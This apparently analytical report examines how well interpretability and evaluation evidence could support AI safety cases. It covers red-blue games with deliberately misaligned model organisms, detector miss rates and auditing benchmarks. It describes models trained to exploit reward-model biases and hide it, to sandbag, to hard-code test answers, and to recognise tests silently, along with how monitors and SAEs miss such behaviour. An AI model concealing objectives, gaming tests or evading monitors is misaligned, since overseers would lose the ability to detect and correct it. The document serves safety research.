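The fourth validation, V1.4, tests the whole method at once. A red team trains a model organism to misbehave in a specific context while avoiding detection, and a blue team tries to catch it using the full procedure. The red team knows the procedure but not which features the blue team has found, because Grosse assumes that an early ASL-4 model would not know them either. In the imagined results, the blue team catches every model organism, some before the simulated deployment and the others while they are misbehaving.

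The red team must also explain how its model organism's flaw could have arisen in real training. Without this rule, it could plant a backdoor so narrow that no detector could reasonably be expected to find it. But people can disagree about what counts as a plausible explanation, and Grosse acknowledges that the details could give either team a large advantage.

It is also unclear what counts as a victory for the blue team. Suppose it loses the first round, improves its methods and wins the next ten. It may have fixed a general weakness, or just learned to catch the kind of model organism this red team tends to make. Good model organisms are hard to create, so there may be too few kinds to tell which, and extra rounds take a lot of resources.

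This uncertainty affects the whole argument, because the red-blue game is the final check for anything the earlier validations might have missed. The game and V1.1 also both rely on model organisms, so success on both would provide much less reassurance if real misalignment arises through mechanisms that nobody thought to imitate.

### The missing levels

The table sets out what researchers would have to show, including the assumption that the model cannot suppress its own features.

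| Requirement | Proposed test | Level stated | Level missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of concern activate whenever the model defects | Examine three model organisms (V1.1) | Every instance, in all three | Number and variety of instances; detection rate in real use |
| The features stay inactive in harmless use | Examine harmless situations (V1.1); count alarms in deployment | No activations in the test; no more than "a handful" in deployment | Size of a handful, and over how many conversations |
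| The features help to cause the harm | Switch them off in the model organisms (V1.1) | Harmful behaviour stops in all three | How many features the developers may switch off; how much other behaviour may change |
| The search misses no important feature | Compare the examples a backdoor needs with the appearances an SAE needs (V1.2) | Enough data to learn a backdoor's features | Both numbers; acceptable chance of a miss |
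| Steering changes what the model believes about being in a test | Observe and manipulate truth features (V1.3) | Behaviour changes as predicted, in similar settings | How similar; how reliably; how small a gap in scores the evaluation must detect |
| The model cannot suppress its own features | None; the developers keep the features out of training | None | Any measure of this ability |
| The whole method catches planted flaws | Red-blue game (V1.4) | The blue team wins every time | Number of rounds; what follows a loss; what counts as a plausible flaw |

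Where the sketch does state a required level, it is usually "all" or "none". The strength of these requirements depends on the size of the experiment. A detector would pass by catching 10 defections out of 10 or 10,000 out of 10,000, but the second result would be far more convincing.

Grosse deliberately omits probabilities from the sketch. Grosse writes that a safety case should ideally end with a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but sets no target for that limit because the target would depend on information that nobody had yet. The individual steps also have no probabilities, because different courses of research could justify very different degrees of confidence in them.

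That is a reasonable way to avoid false precision, but it leaves researchers without a threshold to meet. The control sketch in the same post shows where the numbers would go. Its conclusion is that the model could not have more than an X% chance of doing serious harm without the monitor having more than a Y% chance of flagging it. The interpretability sketch says only "with high probability" there, so a team that built a detector with a 90% success rate could not tell from the sketch whether it was good enough.

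Anthropic's later policies have not filled the gap. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July bases its recommendations to the industry on arguments for safety instead of AI Safety Levels. It recommends that developers of models capable of sabotage make a "strong argument" that the models will not use this capability to make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would settle such questions. Its safety roadmap, updated in May 2026, set a target of October for assessments of its models' behaviour that use interpretability findings and test the assessment methods on intentionally misaligned models. These assessments resemble V1.1 and V1.4, and they also have no stated detection rate.

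Grosse concludes that none of the three sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage, and that probably none will hold up in detail against future evidence. Grosse still thinks they can help set research priorities, because a problem that is hard to solve within one of these arguments is likely to be hard under any strategy.

The control sketch shares some of these problems but not all. It uses the same red-blue game, so it too needs realistic model organisms and a clear definition of victory. It also has to deal with sandbagging. It does not need a clean set of features for harmful intent or a feature for belief, because its monitor can work from the model's outputs alone. Work on model organisms and the rules of the game would therefore remain useful if the interpretability argument failed, while the value of searching for features of high concern depends on that argument or one much like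 it.

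## How much confidence would interpretability evidence have to give?

Anthropic's sketch requires a detector that works "with high probability". The probability needed depends on how the developer will use the result. A researcher looking for the cause of a strange answer can follow up several false leads, but a developer who releases a model because a tool found nothing wrong with it may be unable to undo the harm if the tool missed a problem.

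Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), discusses six uses of interpretability and how much confidence each requires.

| Use | What interpretability would contribute | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging failures | Ideas about why a model misbehaved | Low |
| Red teaming | Hints about which inputs might cause a failure | Low |
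| Monitoring | Warnings of bad behaviour during use | Low for a cheap first check, high for a very reliable monitor |
| Faithful reasoning | A check on whether the model's written reasoning reflects its computation | Any helps, but more is better |
| Amplified oversight | Extra information for whoever judges the model's answers | Hard to rate, because resistance to gaming matters more |
| Alignment evaluations | A check for misalignment before release | Any helps, but high if a safety case rests on it |

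An interpretability tool can be wrong often and still help with debugging or red teaming. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting influential words cut by 35% the time testers took to find inputs that made a model fail. The testers didn't have to trust the highlighting, because they could see whether the model failed.

Amplified oversight can conflict with alignment evaluations because a model trained on a tool's feedback may learn to fool it. For this reason, Anthropic's sketch does not use its features in training.

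Shah and colleagues also rate seven families of technique by how much confidence each gave in April 2025. They rate none high and five low, including SAEs and probes (simple classifiers trained to recognise a concept from a model's internal activity). The two they rate medium both involve changing parts of the model and observing the effect.

Probes rate low because they only find correlations, and a pattern may accompany deception without playing any part in it. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision, show how convincing a misleading tool can be. When researchers replaced the weights in some layers of a classifier with random numbers, some of the maps looked much the same as before, so those maps could not have been showing what the layers had learned.

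### Safety cases based on understanding

The most demanding use is what Shah and colleagues call an understanding-based safety case. Developers would analyse the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, without checking every possible input. In a basic version, they would find an internal process that activates before deception and monitor it, much as Anthropic's alarm does.

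Enumerative safety is a more ambitious version in which researchers would break the model's activity down into all of its features, inspect every one, and show that none is dangerous. This is attractive because the conclusion would cover everything the model can represent, not just its behaviour on a sample of inputs, so it could hold even in situations unlike any test.

This requires researchers to interpret each feature correctly and to know that they have missed none. People's interpretations of SAE features are often incomplete, and an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss a feature. If a model had 10 million features and only one label in 1,000 were wrong, 10,000 labels would be wrong, and any of them could conceal the feature that mattered.

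Even a perfect list of a model's features might not show whether the model is manipulative. An ordinary chatbot needs concepts for what its users believe and how its answers affect them, and a manipulative one would use the same concepts. To tell the two apart, researchers might have to study circuits as well as features.

Shah and colleagues thought enumerative safety was probably unachievable with the techniques of the time. They also judged interpretability "very far" from providing the confidence needed for it to be a main support of a safety case, but they gave no figure for that confidence.

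Developers may not need interpretability evidence straight away. *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, expects near-term safety cases to rely on monitoring what models write and showing that they cannot scheme illegibly. Scheming is illegible if the model disguises its reasoning as something harmless or does most of it internally. Once models can do that, interpretability has to be good enough to monitor the scheming inside them. As of 2024, no technique had proved robust enough for this.

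Clymer and colleagues include interpretability in both control and alignment cases. One of their alignment arguments is that a model would internally represent whether its actions are safe, so developers could try to read that judgement directly. They expected this to require fundamental research advances, and the arguments they rated highest overall relied on other evidence, such as monitoring and the model's written reasoning. They give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe while it is deployed, which provides a number to start from.

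### An illustrative calculation

Apart from that 0.1%, the numbers here are invented to show how the requirement works. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is misaligned. It will test the model with a detector and release it only if the detector finds nothing. To be cautious, it assumes that any misaligned model it releases will cause a catastrophe. Then:

risk = chance of misalignment × chance that the detector misses it

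0.1% = 10% × 1%

The detector can therefore miss at most 1% of misaligned models. One reader of Anthropic's sketch would have been at least 80% confident in a very good detector. That level of confidence would leave a risk of up to 2%, 20 times the acceptable level.

To estimate the miss rate, the developer tries the detector on model organisms. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. A detector that misses half of all misaligned models would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, the miss rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance of happening:

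upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A less cautious method treats every miss rate as equally likely before the test and takes the average afterwards, which is 1/(n + 2).

| Model organisms tested, all caught | 95% upper bound on miss rate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 3.2% |
| 98 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's first validation used three model organisms, which is far too few by either method. With no misses, the developer would need 299 to bring the upper bound down to 1%, or 98 to bring the average down that far. A single miss would raise the 299 to 473. If the developer then used the missed model organism to improve the detector, it would need new model organisms to test the detector fairly.

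The requirement depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If only one in ten undetected misaligned models would cause a catastrophe, the detector could miss 10% of misaligned models, and 29 model organisms would be enough. If the developer tolerated a risk of only 0.01%, it would need 2,995.

The confidence required also depends on whether the detector gets more than one chance. A detector that catches 80% of sabotage attempts would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time if its misses were independent. But if it missed the first attempt because it lacked the relevant feature, it would probably miss the others for the same reason. In some cases, the first attempt might be enough to cause the catastrophe.

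### Are model organisms a fair sample?

The calculation assumes that the model organisms are a random sample of all the ways real models go wrong, and its result depends mostly on this assumption. If 2% of misaligned models are of a kind that no model organism imitates, and the detector misses all of them, its miss rate is at least 2%, however many model organisms it catches.

Variety matters for the same reason. A team could produce 300 model organisms by making 30 variants of each of ten training recipes. If the detector works on either all the variants of a recipe or none of them, the team has in effect run ten tests, and the upper bound is 26% rather than 1%.

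A more basic problem is that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). Strategic deception means that a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Much apparent deception has a simpler explanation. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

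A detector could catch hundreds of models like this without being tested on a strategic deceiver. It could also fail on these models and still work on a real strategic deceiver, since the two kinds of model may have little in common internally.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that model organisms would solve the problem, but concluded that they mostly don't. Ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does without necessarily giving it a deceptive goal. Researchers can instead train a model on documents that present a false claim as true, hoping to give it a known belief that it can then lie about. They still have to check whether the model believes the claim, which is as hard as determining what any other model believes. A model instructed to act as a deceiver readily produces deceptive text, but it may only be playing a part.

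The most clearly labelled examples of deception come from models that write out their intention to deceive. A detector tested only on these models might just be detecting language about deception. Under Apollo Research's condition, safety cases will need interpretability when models can scheme without writing anything incriminating, so these examples differ from the cases the detector would have to catch.

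Smith and colleagues accept that a detector developed on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently test whether it does. They suggest changing what a model believes about its situation and observing whether its deception changes too. A strategic deceiver should give up a lie that it knows its target won't believe, whereas a model lying by trained reflex might continue. This test would be a useful entry requirement for model organisms, but a developer would have to investigate each one carefully, and prompts can change a model's beliefs in ways the researchers did not intend.

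### False alarms

A detector could catch every misaligned model by raising the alarm every time, so a success criterion also needs a limit on false alarms. At a million sessions a day, a monitor that raises one false alarm per 1,000 sessions would raise 1,000 false alarms daily. If each took 15 minutes to investigate, the developer would need about 30 people working full time. If there were one real plot a day, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine, and reviewers might stop taking the alarms seriously. Anthropic's sketch allows only a handful of alarms in total.

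One solution is to check sessions in stages. Shah and colleagues recommend starting with a monitor that uses little compute, such as a probe, and passing suspicious cases to a slower, more reliable one. If the second monitor cleared 99% of the false alarms, only ten a day would reach a person. But it might also clear some real plots. If each monitor missed 1% of the plots it checked, the two together would miss almost 2%, twice the limit in the calculation.

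False alarms are much easier to measure than misses, because developers can test a monitor on millions of ordinary sessions but have far fewer misaligned models to test it on. They can reasonably assume that nearly all of those sessions are harmless. About 3 million harmless sessions without an alarm would give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below one in a million.

### Combining evidence

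Using several detectors could lower the accuracy each one needs. If two detectors each miss 10% of misaligned models, and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 1%. A developer could then show that each detector meets the 10% standard with 29 model organisms, instead of the 299 needed to show that a single detector meets a 1% standard.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how to assess safety cases, do a similar calculation for ordinary software in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). They suppose that testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and that automated analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

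It is hard to show that the detectors' failures are independent. Even if at least one detector catches each of the 29 model organisms, the upper bound on how often both miss is still 9.8%. Showing directly that the joint miss rate is below 1% would again take 299 model organisms. In effect, the developer has to replace the other 270 model organisms with a good reason to believe that the detectors fail from different causes.

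Interpretability tools often share causes of failure. A probe and an SAE may read the same internal activity, and researchers may have developed both with the same model organisms. Suppose each tool misses 10% of misaligned models. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same model 1% of the time. If both always miss the same 5% of models and their other misses are independent, that figure rises to about 5.3%. An interpretability tool and a monitor that reads only the model's outputs would probably share fewer causes of failure.

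Bloomfield and Rushby show how much doubt about independence can lower confidence. If the assessors are only 90% confident that the two software checks are different enough, the combined confidence falls from 99.5% to 89.5%, which is below the 95% from testing alone. This seems too low if the only worry is that the checks overlap, because testing would still give 95% confidence even if the other check added nothing. Including that possibility raises the combined figure to about 99%. The lower figure makes more sense if the same mistaken assumption could invalidate both checks.

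Independent detectors can catch what others miss, but most safety cases also contain steps that all have to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a fragment of the cyber template with seven such components. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. The paper describes this as extremely difficult to achieve, and the fragment is a small part of the full argument.

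Bloomfield and Rushby devised the methods behind that result but no longer recommend them for general use. The calculated confidence falls with every added claim, so a thorough argument can score lower than a careless one. They now choose a formula according to how the claims support each other. When they reworked part of the cyber example, they found multiplication was right because people have to detect an attack, then revise the safety case, then take the system offline.

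Anthropic's alarm has three similar steps: detection, human review and intervention. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, about 3% of plots would get through. To keep that share at 1%, each step could fail only about once in 300 attempts.

There is also a difference between the risk stated in a safety case and the developer's confidence in the argument for it. Suppose the developer in the illustrative calculation tests 299 model organisms and concludes that the risk is 0.1%, but is only 95% sure that the argument is sound. If the argument is wrong, the detector may be useless and the risk returns to 10%. The overall risk is then:

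95% × 0.1% + 5% × 10% ≈ 0.6%

Nearly all of this total comes from doubt about the argument. Testing thousands more model organisms of the same kind could lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas raising confidence in the argument from 95% to 99% would cut it to about 0.2%. In that situation, the developer would do better to investigate whether its model organisms resemble real misaligned models than to make more model organisms.

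## How close do current interpretability results come?

Researchers have tested parts of what Anthropic's sketch requires, but none set out to support a claim in a safety case. They mostly wanted to compare auditing tools, find out whether SAEs were worth using, or improve the scores used to judge interpretability tools. Their results therefore need some translation before they can be compared with the sketch's requirements or with the 1% miss rate in the illustrative calculation.

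### Finding planted flaws

The sketch's red-blue game resembles an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. For their model organism, they trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

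All four teams examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how often auditors would miss a flaw in a different one. Success also depended on access to the training data. When Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may have been useful mainly for searching for incriminating documents, and a real misaligned model's training data might not contain any.

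In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried the game with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), contains two adapted copies of the model. The verbaliser turns the model's activity at a single step into a few short passages of English. The reconstructor turns the English back into numbers, and training rewards the pair when these numbers are close to the original activity. They trained their NLA without the invented documents.

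In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with the NLA and no training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal a motive that conversation with the model does not, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Comparing this with a 1% miss rate is a little unfair, because the auditor had to explain the root cause, and a developer might hold back a model just for behaving oddly. However, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found.

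The test was also not completely blind, because the researchers applied the NLA to a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Output from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not their connection to reward models. Someone auditing a model with an unknown flaw would not know which layer to read.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They made four versions of each, combining two ways of instilling the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt.

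With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped on the easiest models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

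A tool can do harm by distracting the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to flaws they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. The investigator could also fail to use good evidence. When one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Anthropic's alarm similarly depends on people recognising what a flagged session means.

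Internal access may still be useful. With an SAE, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without it, although the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two of the text-only tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, which is one of the threats in Anthropic's sketch.

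AuditBench has two gaps as a test of a safety case requirement. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often a tool would flag a model that has none. It is also too small. A tool that identified the behaviour in all 56 models would have a 95% upper bound of about 5% on its miss rate, or 19% if a tool that finds one of the four versions of a behaviour always finds the other three. Sheshadri and colleagues add that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

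### Detecting concerning reasoning

The sketch's alarm needs a detector that activates whenever the model reasons about causing harm and at no other time. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a related task, recognising harmful intent in users' requests. They compared SAE features with a linear probe trained directly on the model's internal activity. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 for a harder test with unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

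They had expected the SAE to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the probe scored 0.999, which is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples well. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

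This was partly because the SAE had discarded relevant information. When the team trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. A developer who checked only familiar data would have seen almost no loss.

Other comparisons mostly agree. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues found no way of adding SAEs to simpler methods that consistently improved results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say they were repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Apollo Research also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, but Bricken and colleagues found SAEs slightly better at detecting biological misuse. After its own results and this parallel work, the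 DeepMind team gave basic SAE research lower priority.

The sketch's alarm could use a probe instead of an SAE, but a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. Harmful requests are easy to collect, but researchers lack confirmed examples of strategic deception. In addition, the harmful intent in DeepMind's experiment was the user's, not the model's.

A score of 0.999 also doesn't show that false alarms are rare enough. Even if all 3,850 unfamiliar prompts had been harmless and the probe had flagged none of them, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be about one in 1,300, far above the one in 60 million required in the example based on Anthropic's sketch.

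SAEs helped the researchers check their experiment. A feature that responds to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers corrected this before training the probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. A safety case will need checks like this, although Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods.

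A detector also depends on the model representing its secret when its internal activity is read. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to hide information such as a secret word. Reading internal activity worked better than reading the answers alone, but other attacks worked better still. One reason was that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case its internal activity may contain no trace of it.

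NLAs could in theory detect reasoning that nobody has labelled. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. An AI judge then tried to tell from the NLA's text whether the mark had caused the mistake.

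The judge's accuracy rose early in the NLA's training and then levelled off, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method raised it further. The researchers suggest that a model's internal activity may contain little information about what it would have done in other circumstances. They also cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which several interpretability tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This is a serious problem for a safety case, which has to predict behaviour in untested situations.

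The amount of computation these tools need limits how developers can use them. An NLA writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation it reads, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An NLA could help researchers investigate an alarm, but a different tool would have to raise it.

SAEs take less compute to run but produce too much output. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. The company has tried averaging the model's activity over a whole turn of conversation before applying an SAE. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time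 with averaged features, compared with 95% with ordinary ones. Averaging might also hide a brief thought. Bazzani and Mossing found that the longer the stretch of text they averaged over, the less often an NLA could recover a secret word.

Results are more encouraging on whether a tool keeps working when the model changes, which one version of the sketch's first validation requires. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes applying unchanged verbalisers to copies of their models that had been trained to hint at a secret word. Given identical text from three such copies, a verbaliser gave three different answers, so it was not just rewriting the text. But this training altered the models only slightly, and the later stages of training a frontier model may change far more.

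### Changing what a model believes about a test

The sketch also requires a way to make a model believe that a test is over, and evidence that its behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have done part of this with Claude Opus 4.6. They ran an NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if any explanation described such awareness. By this measure, it was aware on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, though it never expressed this suspicion in its written output in the latter tests. The figure for ordinary Claude.ai conversations was below 1%.

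They then tried to change the model's belief that it was being tested. They measured how its activity differed between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a matched control prompt, then added or subtracted that difference as the model worked. The NLA's measure rose or fell as predicted on all six evaluations. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried.

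Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these experiments track some difference between tests and real use, but object that the difference may not be a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way. Their broader objection to NLAs is that a successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activity, but the text could still be wrong about what that activity does.

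The measure can also miss awareness. On a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes something.

These results show that the NLA's readings change, but the sketch requires the model's behaviour to change. An experiment on rewards comes closer to that. Opus was asked for an odd number, but its instructions hinted that even numbers would be rewarded, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA's explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited explanations back into internal activity, and added the difference to Opus's own activity at one token.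 Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with no change or with a random one.

That is roughly what the sketch's third validation requires, but the effect was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the edit may have changed how the model represented its instructions, or only its tendency to give a certain kind of answer.

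Researchers have built model organisms that sandbag and others that recognise evaluations, but the Opus experiments used neither to check the steering.

### Missed features

The sketch's second validation requires enough data for the SAE to learn every important feature. Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check against, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activity generated from 3,200 features the researchers had chosen. An average of 20 features were active at a time, but some of the 3,200 were active about once in 16 samples and others about once in 300,000. The researchers gave each SAE the correct number of features to find.

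All four types of SAE recovered about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. In a simpler version where every feature was equally common, the best type found 99.9% of the features and the others found almost none, with a similar level of reconstruction for the three that failed.

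Real activity may have a different structure, so these percentages don't measure how many features an SAE misses in Claude. But they confirm that an SAE can get a respectable reconstruction score while missing most features. The bias towards common features is especially bad for the sketch because its features of high concern should almost never be active in normal use.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the usual scores on real models. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them, which should have prevented the SAEs from learning much. These SAEs scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. For precise edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. These scores therefore can't establish that ordinary SAEs learned something real, though they may have.

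In the auditing game, the SAE trained without the invented documents missed a feature that mattered. It had features for particular biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. An auditor could have inspected every feature in that SAE without finding the hidden motivation.

NLAs are also incomplete, although they are not limited to a fixed list of features. Those for Claude models recover 60% to 80% of the variation at one layer, and their verbalisers may be unable to describe some information. More training doesn't reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLAs kept improving at reconstruction after they had started getting worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model solved mathematics problems. Training for the best reconstruction would therefore have produced a worse tool for those purposes.

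### Formal limits

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines how inaccurate a tool's account of a model can become when someone rewords the input. It studies SAEs and transcoders, similar tools that imitate one part of the model's computation. In the paper's example, a small change of wording switched the features for a request about growing a pathogen culture to features about workplace culture. An auditor relying on the features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

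Rewording a sentence can change which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are most active. In an SAE for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replacing a single word with a synonym could leave only about 11 of the 20 most active features in the top 20, averaged across layers. In an SAE for the newer Gemma 2 2B, about 17 or 18 remained. When another AI model rephrased the whole sentence, these figures fell to about 5 and 14.

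They also calculated guarantees. For a set of internal states that covers many rewordings of a sentence, software for verifying neural networks looks for a number δ such that:

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every state h in the set

This means that no single number in the reconstruction differs from its original value by more than δ. The verifier proves an upper bound on the worst error, and deliberate attacks give a lower bound. Both bounds grew in later layers of GPT-2, so the poor result there was not just due to a weak verifier.

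Ladner and Althoff's bounds apply to particular tools, mostly for GPT-2, and do not prove that interpretability cannot work. Training an SAE with the verifier in mind cut the guaranteed worst error by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive rewording. GPT-2 itself may be partly responsible, since it changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings, and an accurate tool should show different features when the model's computation changes.

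Developers making a safety case should therefore test a detector on many wordings of the same harmful plan. The guarantees are harder to use because each covers only one layer, and the sets of states are still too small to join into a guarantee for the whole model. A small δ also limits only the reconstruction error, so it has the same weakness as any reconstruction score. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that a tool could meet the standard and still have no feature for something unsafe.

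### The field's assessment of its methods

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed interpretability research in November to ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as deception.

Some researchers see a need for standardised evaluation and propose a framework with five dimensions for judging claims about a model's internals. They also cite recent calls for such claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. The auditing benchmarks meet that standard fairly well, because an investigator either identifies the planted behaviour or doesn't, and other researchers can repeat the test, whereas a label on an SAE feature is much harder to prove wrong.

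Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as one approach among many and discuss how to combine it with behavioural evaluation. They warn that a partial or incorrect understanding of a model can create false confidence, and they list the fidelity of proxies as an open problem.

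## What do inability cases require of evaluations?

Developers can do without interpretability for now if they can show that a model can't cause a particular harm. The usual evidence is a low score on an evaluation. Two published inability arguments, one about cyberattacks and one about scheming, show that a low score means the model is safe only if many other assumptions hold.

### From a cyberattack to a test score

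The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues starts with a risk model that specifies an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the AI system to attack critical national infrastructure.

Developers can't test every possible attack, so they begin with the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system can't help with these, Goemans and colleagues think it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. This assumes that the same tasks are difficult for AI systems and people. A system could be bad at a beginner's task but good at an expert's, so evaluators would be wise to check some harder risk models too.

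Developers can't write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of, so under the template they monitor the system for new kinds of attack after release and take it offline if necessary. This part of the argument depends on how fast the developer responds, not on what the model can do. It is weakest for models with public weights, because the developer can't recall the copies.

Researchers then turn the risk model into proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises where the solver must find text hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding vulnerabilities and another tests exploiting them. A computer can mark the answers, so the tests are easy to repeat, but researchers still need expert judgment or experiments to establish that a model that fails them would also be of little use in a real attack.

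In an evaluation, the model can attempt the tasks alone as an agent or with some human oversight, or people can attempt them with the model's help, which is called an uplift study. One method can't replace the others, because a non-expert might get little from chatting with the model, while a skilled attacker could build it into an agent that does much better.

The last step is to establish the threshold. The claim fails if the model raises a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, so researchers need to know how both groups perform without the model. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the tasks and non-experts using the model solve 25%. That gap would support the claim, but if only a handful of apprentices took part, their true average might be 25%, and the model would have reached the threshold. Volunteers in a study may also lack the motivation of real attackers.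 Goemans and colleagues say that a shortage of reliable uplift data makes an inability case less credible.

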